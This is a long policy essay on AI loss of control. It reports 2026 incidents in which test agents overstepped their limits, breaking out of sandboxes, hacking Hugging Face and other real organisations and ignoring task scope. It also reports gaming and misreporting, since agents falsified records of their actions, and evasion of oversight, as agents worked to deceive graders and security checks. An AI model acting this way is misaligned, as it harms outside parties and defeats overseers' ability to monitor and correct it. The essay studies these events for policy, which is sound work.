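OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and from 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

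The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to break through to the internet to get them. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a software library that many agents shared, asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found notes like this and wrote their own, turning the library into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet.

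An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the company's security incident responders didn't grasp its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the library, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the library, which wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

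A day after testing resumed, an agent that had worked out that its task was impossible set up a new board and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, created mailboxes and agreed on words for putting a job on hold or vetoing it. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments.

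Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task, which was enough to pass. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a grader would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating, so they spent much of their effort looking for a way to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find information about the grader.

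Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Nearly all mentioned learning about the grader, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Learning about the grader seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers. The motive matters because an agent that copies an answer is cheating on a task, while one that studies how to deceive its grader is working against people's ability to check it.

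OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. The test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed at any time by submitting the flags they had.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. They ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure, took credentials for other services and copied four private code repositories and some private data. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having deep access across several.

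Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely changed what they did. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. No agent tried to alert a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

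Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents' reasoning was almost always about deceiving the automated grader, though they also worked on ways past automated security checks at both companies. Reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak.

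### Who noticed, and how long containment took

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, since it's unlikely that so many would exhaust their budgets together. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe.

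On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a security alert led staff back to ExploitGym. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day. The alert came 11 days after the new board and 68 days after the first note in May.

OpenAI took another ten days to contain the incident. On 20 July, it blocked the test, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, it had shut down the known work involving that family of research models. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

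OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. It says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after improving its monitoring with this incident in mind.

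The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although Wijk and colleagues say this took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The investigators could not run the main model. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They saw no sign that it lied to them but aren't confident that they would have noticed.

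### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases were in April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

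The models had instructions to find a flag on another machine, and Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. This was false, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time.
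- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped without prompting when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This view is fair for much of what happened, since a model in a hacking exercise can reasonably treat the computers around it as part of the exercise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models that recognised a real system continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes this reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs.

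Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness. The more often developers put models through realistic simulations, the more reason a model has to doubt that what it sees is real.

AISI ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated anything so severe. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed further cases on the same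 day, 4 August, and that some of the attempts succeeded.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several later disclosures. On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfiguration gave it internet access during a test by Irregular. On 18 September, Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. On 28 September, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

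News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal test results came on the same day.

Anthropic went further and delayed training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that training would start in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and had already found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

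Some of the disclosures are linked, so they should not each be treated as independent evidence that the danger is growing. Irregular was involved in both Anthropic's incidents and Meta's. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's had given it a reason to look, and some of the events disclosed from July to September had taken place in April and May. The increase in reports is partly the result of more searching, and it also suggests that there were cases nobody had looked for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

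### Was it a loss of control?

The answer for the Hugging Face incident depends on the definition. The table applies the main ones to it.

| Definition | Does the incident meet it? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, loss of control | No | Nobody died or suffered an injury |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | Arguably | Agents falsified records, but the link to a catastrophic risk is open to dispute |
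| EU code, loss of control | Yes, as evidence of the risk | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, though it could shut them down once it knew |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, loss-of-control scenario | Yes | The agents broke rules and went beyond their intended scope |
| AI Kill Switch Act, covered incident | Probably not | The agents were taking a structured test, and most ran on a model that OpenAI did not offer to others |
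| Stix and colleagues' three degrees | Deviation | Nothing suggests a cost near $1.4 billion |

It is least clear whether the episode falls under California's deception clause. The clause exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exemption doesn't apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a grader and not the company's monitoring, but a grader is one way a developer monitors a model, and the agents also worked on getting past OpenAI's automated security checks. The harder question is whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. The state could point to how quickly the agents took over servers at a real company, and OpenAI could reply that the agents used this access to look for information about a test.

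The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover this incident, although its sponsors cite it as a reason for the bill. The agents' conduct fits the bill's definition well, since they pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend and tampered with records of their actions. But the bill excludes events during structured testing, and it covers AI systems that a developer offers to third parties, whereas the main model was purely internal. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, so the government's best argument for using its emergency power might have rested on those agents. Even that argument would fail if a court decided that the agents were still undergoing structured testing after they escaped.

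Stix and colleagues' scale puts the break-in in the same category as a deleted database. There is no published estimate of the break-in's cost, but even $100 million would score 54, well below the 62 needed to count as a bounded loss of control. The scale is reasonable as a measure of damage, but it would be a bad guide to how much attention a government should give the break-in, because the agents' ability to coordinate and break into real systems matters far more than what they happened to do with it.

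### A warning or a badly run test?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the outside investigators used the same phrase in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that the incident might be the last such warning people get.

Others saw the behavior as more ordinary. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. A reader of the investigator's post suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information sometimes helped. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", a term he applies to the AISI case in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*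 (2026).

A lot of evidence supports this milder reading. Of the tasks agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI had removed safeguards that customers' agents would have had. Its preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The attacks by Claude, Muse and Gemini on outside organisations, like the one on Hugging Face, took place in hacking tests, where the models were assigned to break into systems.

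The agents also showed little interest in their own survival, and they didn't seem to be struggling against people who were trying to stop them. Several deliberately risked or ended their own runs to get information that might help the others. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and waited, and another told the board that a login no longer worked.

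But the theory of misspecified goals predicts that an agent may pursue an assigned goal too hard, like the records agent that learned only to finish the job. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded such behavior. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

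Impossible tasks also arise outside hacking tests. The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet whose links were broken, which could happen in any office. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may become more common, because customers will give agents many impossible tasks and developers are making agents more persistent and collaborative to make them more useful.

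Humans did regain control, but most of the attacking agents had stopped before Hugging Face locked out the rest, and OpenAI only found out a week later. Nobody knows how the agents would have responded to a determined effort to stop them at the height of the attack. About two days after OpenAI's one earlier attempt to clean up, on 5 and 6 July, agents had a new board and new access to the internet. They weren't necessarily reacting to the clean-up, since most had probably never come across the old board in use.

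The agents got past technical barriers, ignored instructions about the scope of their work and went unnoticed for days by the people responsible for them, so they circumvented both direction and monitoring. Neither investigation shows them defeating a person who was trying to shut them down. The incident is strong evidence that the agents can get past controls and tend to break rules when they can't do a task honestly, but it provides little evidence about whether they would resist being stopped.

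### How far 2026 answers the sceptics

A year before these events, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a system's developers or users. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers had attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in studies of scheming and asked for more rigorous methods.

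In 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that did real damage to the company, which had no part in the test. No researcher wrote the attack, so it is harder to dismiss than a model's blackmail in a fictional company, which a sceptic could call a response to the researchers' story. The evidence also includes rates as well as individual incidents. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. The two rates are so far apart that the circumstances of a test must matter a great deal, and governments can't use either to estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

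Other parts of the criticism still apply. Wijk and colleagues describe agents as excited, altruistic and reluctant, and illustrate this with vivid passages picked out by another AI model. They warn that this model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. An agent that writes about helping its peers may also be producing the kind of text that its training in teamwork rewarded. The explanations of the attack are therefore less certain than the fact that it happened.

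The evidence most lacks a controlled comparison. Anthropic's three models behaved differently, and only the newest stopped, but each faced a different situation, so the company rightly draws no firm conclusion. OpenAI's comparison with its product settings is closer to an experiment, but OpenAI ran it itself and calls the results preliminary. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. They could then give OpenAI's research model the same impossible tasks with and without a message board, or with a clear way to report that a task can't be done, and count how often it attacked anything. This experiment is still possible because OpenAI has kept the model's weights in restricted storage.

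## Why prepare before the capability has been shown?

Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can hold out against people determined to stop it. A government could reasonably ask why it should hire staff and pass laws to deal with an ability that may never appear. Advocates of early preparation give four answers: institutions take years to build, the harm may be irreversible, tests may miss the ability when it arrives, and governments may lose the means to restrain AI while they wait.

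Some ways of preparing cost much more than others. Before the records agent starts work, the company could decide who may close the agent's account at night and check that the backup works. That would take an afternoon and wouldn't restrict the agent. If the company instead refused to use any agent until someone proved it safe, it would lose whatever the agent would have earned. Governments face a similar choice between creating a legal power and using it. A law that lets officials halt a dangerous training run costs fairly little until someone uses it, but halting the run could cost a developer billions.

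### Laws take years

Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems improve from month to month, whereas a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could begin enforcing the act's rules on general-purpose models about 63 months later, on 2 August 2026 (the date given in BISI's briefing on the report).

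If the length of task that AI agents could complete doubled every seven months, it doubled nine times in those 63 months. An official working on the proposal in 2021 would have had to imagine agents that could do tasks roughly 500 times as long (2⁹ = 512) as agents could do then.

If the next law took only two years, but the length of tasks AI agents can do doubled every four months, task length would double six times before the law took effect. Agents that could do one-hour tasks when legislators began could then do 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work. At the seven-month pace, they could do tasks of about 11 hours.

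Either figure could be badly wrong. The trend that Bengio and colleagues cite in the safety report is for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, which is too unreliable for many jobs. The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as incomplete information. Measurements of the newest models are unreliable too, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of 24. Progress could slow if revenue disappoints investors, who may then not pay for larger training runs. The largest runs cost about $500 million when the safety report came out, and it cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research.

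An AI agent that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous. One that can finish 64 hours of programming might still be unable to evade an attentive IT department for ten minutes.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considers four futures plausible for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gives a historical parallel for each. For example, passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, so forecasts that extended the trend in 1960 were too high. DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

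The argument from lead time holds despite this uncertainty, because it depends only on a reasonable chance that AI will improve faster than governments can respond. It is a stronger argument for building oversight institutions early than for writing detailed technical rules early. In a crisis, a parliament can pass a short law in days, but it can't produce a team of experienced inspectors that quickly. In their *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the institutions overseeing AI would need far more money and talent than almost any current plan would give them. Detailed technical rules are less suited to being written years ahead, because developers may have moved on to other methods before the rules apply.

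### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments often regulate after something has gone wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading. Acting after the crash was tolerable because the market recovered.

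People might not get a second chance after losing control of a very capable AI system. If it had copied itself onto servers that nobody could find, a better law passed the following year might not help. This possibility is a large part of why Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation".

None of the known incidents of 2026 caused an irreversible loss of control. The argument for preparing now is about more capable systems, so it depends on reasoning about what those systems could do rather than on a record of past losses. This is a weakness, but an unavoidable one, because waiting for such a record would mean preparing only after irreversible losses had occurred.

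Government action can also be hard to undo. In their follow-up essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance. They worry that controls on AI would permanently extend the state's power over what people may build and publish. Governments concerned about irreversibility should therefore favour preparations they can reverse, such as powers that lapse unless the legislature renews them.

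### Abilities that tests miss

A government that waits for proof that AI systems can circumvent human control assumes that someone will find this ability soon after it appears. But tests can miss it, either because testers fail to draw it out or because the system recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. If testers find the ability a year late and the resulting law takes two years, the law arrives three years after the ability appeared.

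No test can completely rule out a hidden ability in complex software, even a spreadsheet program, so that possibility alone doesn't justify emergency powers. It becomes a reason to prepare only when there is separate evidence that the ability is plausible. There is some evidence for frontier models, which have broken into well-defended networks and worked for many hours without help. The risk of a missed ability is then a good reason to start preparing earlier than the test results alone would suggest, but it doesn't show how much earlier.

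### How the means of restraint could disappear

A government that waits might later decide that it has to restrain AI development and find that it no longer can. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how this could happen. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written a paper on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI activities. He is not neutral, but much of his argument concerns technical facts that others can check.

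To stop the training of dangerous models, governments would need to prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also need to track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and let rival countries verify all of this. The plan works only while training a dangerous model takes a lot of equipment. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run.

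Barnett lists 15 ways of losing this ability. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

| Group | Examples | How hard to reverse, according to Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread to places nobody tracks; more countries learn to make them; someone defeats the monitoring | Difficult, except for defeated monitoring, which is reversible |
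| Limits on training | Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed; developers spread training across many small sites | Almost impossible for better algorithms; difficult for spread-out training |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; someone releases it; it can survive without human help | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI; companies gain influence; rival states refuse inspection | Difficult for dependence; reversible for the other two |

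Tracking AI chips is practical for now because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. But smuggled chips often leave no formal records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Even if untracked chips remained a small share of the total, there could eventually be enough of them for a dangerous training run. Some governments might also stockpile chips because they expect a ban.

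Better algorithms would make hidden chips more useful. Estimates suggest that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. After three years at the slow rate, it would need 100,000 / 3³, or about 3,700 chips, which inspectors might still find. At the fast rate, it would need 100,000 / 60³, which is less than one chip. The fast rate probably wouldn't hold for three years, but the estimates are too far apart to predict how long a limit on training would stay effective.

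Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control every computer that could run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also spreads copies across many chips, so a developer that deleted its model couldn't prove this to a rival government. If the model could spread and survive without human help, the remaining options would be drastic. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even the pulses might fail, because some data centres are shielded against them.

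The political obstacles would mostly build up gradually, as businesses came to depend on AI and investors put money into further progress. A war between the United States and China could end any hope of mutual inspection much faster. But Barnett sees a precedent for such inspection in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

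Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Governments might pass a point of no return without realising it until later. Barnett therefore wants them to act early with measures that would not halt AI development and that he considers relatively cheap, such as chips that report their location, better enforcement of export controls, compulsory reporting by developers, and talks between the United States and China.

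This reasoning is persuasive, but an unknown point of no return is a reason to act early only if it is still ahead. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a directly harmful model, or if someone could modify it to do so. He assumes no existing model qualifies. Since AI companies already use their models for research on future ones, that assumption may not hold for long.

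He would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead, which a university or a small country might find a considerable burden. Governments that want less than a worldwide halt probably have more time, because they can still order a company to switch off a model in a known data centre, however many chips are hidden elsewhere.

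Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar trends. In their 2026 essay, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that rival states can match frontier models within months, so any attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands would gain little time and require ever harsher enforcement. Barnett thinks advanced chips are a usable bottleneck for now. Both views are partly right, because chips limit who can train the next frontier model much more than who can run one that is already public. The remaining disagreement is about whether a barrier that will erode is worth defending, which depends mostly on what governments would do with the extra time.

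### What preparation would have to achieve

A simple rule for deciding whether to prepare is that the cost should be less than the expected loss it prevents:

C < p × L × s

Here C is the cost of preparing, p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, and s is the share of that loss that preparation would avert. The break-even probability, above which preparing is worthwhile, is therefore

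p = C / (L × s)

In an example with invented numbers, a country spends $200 million a year for ten years, or $2 billion in total, on specialists, testing facilities and legal powers. Losing control of an AI system would cost it $1 trillion, and being prepared would avert 10% of that. The preparation is worth its cost if the chance of such an event during the decade is higher than $2 billion / ($1 trillion × 0.1), or 2%.

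The break-even probability depends heavily on the assumptions. If preparation averts only 1% of the loss, it rises to 20%. If preparation averts 10% but the loss is $30 billion, about the cost of the cheapest scenario that Stix and colleagues priced, it is 67%.

A government needs much stronger evidence to use a power than to create it. Suppose that halting frontier development would cost the country $200 billion in lost benefits and avert half of the $1 trillion loss. A halt would then break even if the probability of that loss were 40%. A government that put the risk at 10% should create the power to halt development but not use it yet.

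The two decisions aren't fully independent, though, because officials might use the power by mistake. If there is a 5% chance during the decade of a needless halt costing $200 billion, the expected cost of preparing rises by $10 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 2% to 12%. A government that put the risk at 10% should not build the power unless it could make a mistaken halt less likely. In this example, good limits on the power matter far more than the cost of the staff.

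The rule fails if the loss has no upper bound. If the original loss were a million times larger, the break-even probability would fall from 2% to two in 100 million. With an infinite loss, any probability above zero would justify any finite cost, including that of a ban on computers. The same reasoning would also justify the opposite policy, because someone could claim a tiny chance that a government with power over AI would itself cause an endless catastrophe, and the rule can't be used to compare one infinite loss with another.

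Narayanan and Kapoor are right that cost-benefit calculations that use infinite values tend to produce absurd conclusions. A large but finite figure avoids this. At $550 trillion, the top of the scale that Stix and colleagues use, the break-even probability in the example is about one in 27,500. People who want to prepare would still have to argue that the risk is at least that high.

### Forecasts and the evidence dilemma

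Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, and that a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophes have no comparable record or precise model, so estimates depend on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude.

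Forecasts of timing vary widely, partly because they predict different things. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues took seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people across many critical fields within that decade or the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also criticise a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defines parity by exam performance, which is a poor guide to whether AI can do a professional's job.

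The safety report cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in forecasting AI gave this a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in many fields, gave it 8%, or 18% in scenarios where AI did better than people on month-long research projects. None of these forecasts is about the ability to circumvent human control, and a government can't simply put one of them into the rule. It can instead ask whether it is confident that the risk is below its break-even figure. Experts disagree so much that few governments could be confident that the risk is below 2%, though there is also no good evidence that it is above 40%.

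In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly, and developers keep much of it private. A government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. The safety report recommends no particular policy, but says that managing loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation".

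Governments can reduce the dilemma by starting with measures that produce evidence. People who disagree about much else in AI policy largely support such measures. The *Science* paper and Barnett both call for compulsory incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and more government insight into AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, along with more technical expertise in government, because they expect these to help however AI develops.

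*Radical Optionality* makes a broader case for building government capacity, one that doesn't depend on a confident forecast. It assumes a real possibility that AI will cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and deep uncertainty about what such systems could do. It also assumes that governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such large consequences for national security. If so, they should learn how to oversee it beforehand. The assumption that oversight is inevitable matters most, and it is plausible because many governments have already begun to oversee frontier models.

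### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly and under human control. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Organisations adopt a technology even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI system would therefore have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its owners would shut it down and its makers would redesign it.

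They accept that AI models can deceive people, but regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add defences outside the model. They consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, and think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power companies would get better defences, and security experts would earn rewards for reporting flaws. The 2026 essay cites automated tools that have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but they came to be used mainly for defence. By contrast, the US government once tried to restrict encryption, which later made online banking possible, and even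 opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software.

The case made in *AI as Normal Technology* is serious, and resilience is worth having whether or not AI systems ever resist control. But slow adoption protects less than the paper suggests. The paper argues that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came out of a developer's own test. OpenAI shut down the main model responsible afterwards, much as the paper's paperclip example predicts, but the harm had already reached another company. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make it a normal technology.

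Their later essay is mostly about people who misuse AI, and its argument is weaker when applied to loss of control. The essay gives three signs of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and it bypasses normal government. A rule against dangerous training runs would still act on expected harm. But if a model escapes during training, the developer is directly responsible, unlike the maker of a misused tool. And a law that a legislature has debated in advance, with limits and court review, bypasses normal government much less than a decree issued in a crisis. By the essay's own criteria, early preparation can therefore make a later intervention less extraordinary.

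Critics of government powers to halt AI training would still worry about where such powers lead, and they ask supporters to say exactly where they would stop. That is reasonable, because an agency that can halt one training run may well want to approve all of them. But the critics also advise policymakers to prepare to change course if AI develops differently than the critics expect. A government without specialists or legal powers would struggle to do this.

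One form of resilience, the release of open models, conflicts directly with restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because they increase competition and give defenders access, but acknowledge that openness could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Nobody can recall released weights, so a government that wants to keep both resilience and restraint as options would need to treat the release of the most capable models more cautiously than other open research.

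### Rules that come too early

Early rules may also regulate the wrong thing. Several American laws and bills determine which models they cover by the amount of computing power used in training. Developers have since found ways to improve a model's performance by using more computing power when people run it, so the amount used in training is a weaker indicator of what the model can do. Legislators who wrote that measure into a statute may have to amend it while the technology keeps changing.

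Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science* that strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slows. People who believe that AI will never be able to circumvent human control have less reason to oppose such a rule, because they should expect it never to take effect. But the rule depends on somebody noticing the capability. If tests miss it, the requirements won't take effect when people need them, so the rule can't replace officials who look for other signs.

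A related worry is that regulation will protect the largest companies from competition. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for models above a certain computing threshold to undergo compulsory outside testing for risks including loss of control. According to the Indian news channel Public TV, he also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. A sceptic might point out that Anthropic can afford tests more easily than a new competitor can. If testing costs $5 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run but doubles the cost of a $5 million one.

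The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers and low-risk research, as Bengio and colleagues recommend. California similarly requires safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These exemptions work while only rich companies can build dangerous models. As training gets cheaper, legislators will have to include smaller companies or leave more dangerous models unregulated.

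The answer is less convincing for measures that limit who may have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a few companies supply the models behind most applications, a flaw in one model will affect every application built on it. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Barnett's plan to make chips easier to track by steering small buyers towards large cloud companies has a similar problem, since it would make those companies more powerful.

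The last objection is that preparing for a possible future danger takes attention away from people AI harms today. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophes that worry Bengio and Barnett. A legislature that spends its limited time on escaped AI systems has less time to deal with software that unfairly rejects job applicants.

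In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues replied that addressing present and future risks is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions. That is only partly true. Technically skilled officials with a legal right to inspect AI companies could investigate biased software as well as an agent that broke out of a test, but tracking chips does almost nothing for a job applicant rejected by biased software. Doubts about future risks are also no reason to leave present harms alone, as a review in the legal journal Jotwell observes of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It would make sense for a government with little money to hire the inspectors first.

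## How would a government know that the capability was near?

For much of 2026, governments learned about misbehaving AI agents late, from the companies that had built them. On 18 June US time (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in.

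### The Medicare portal

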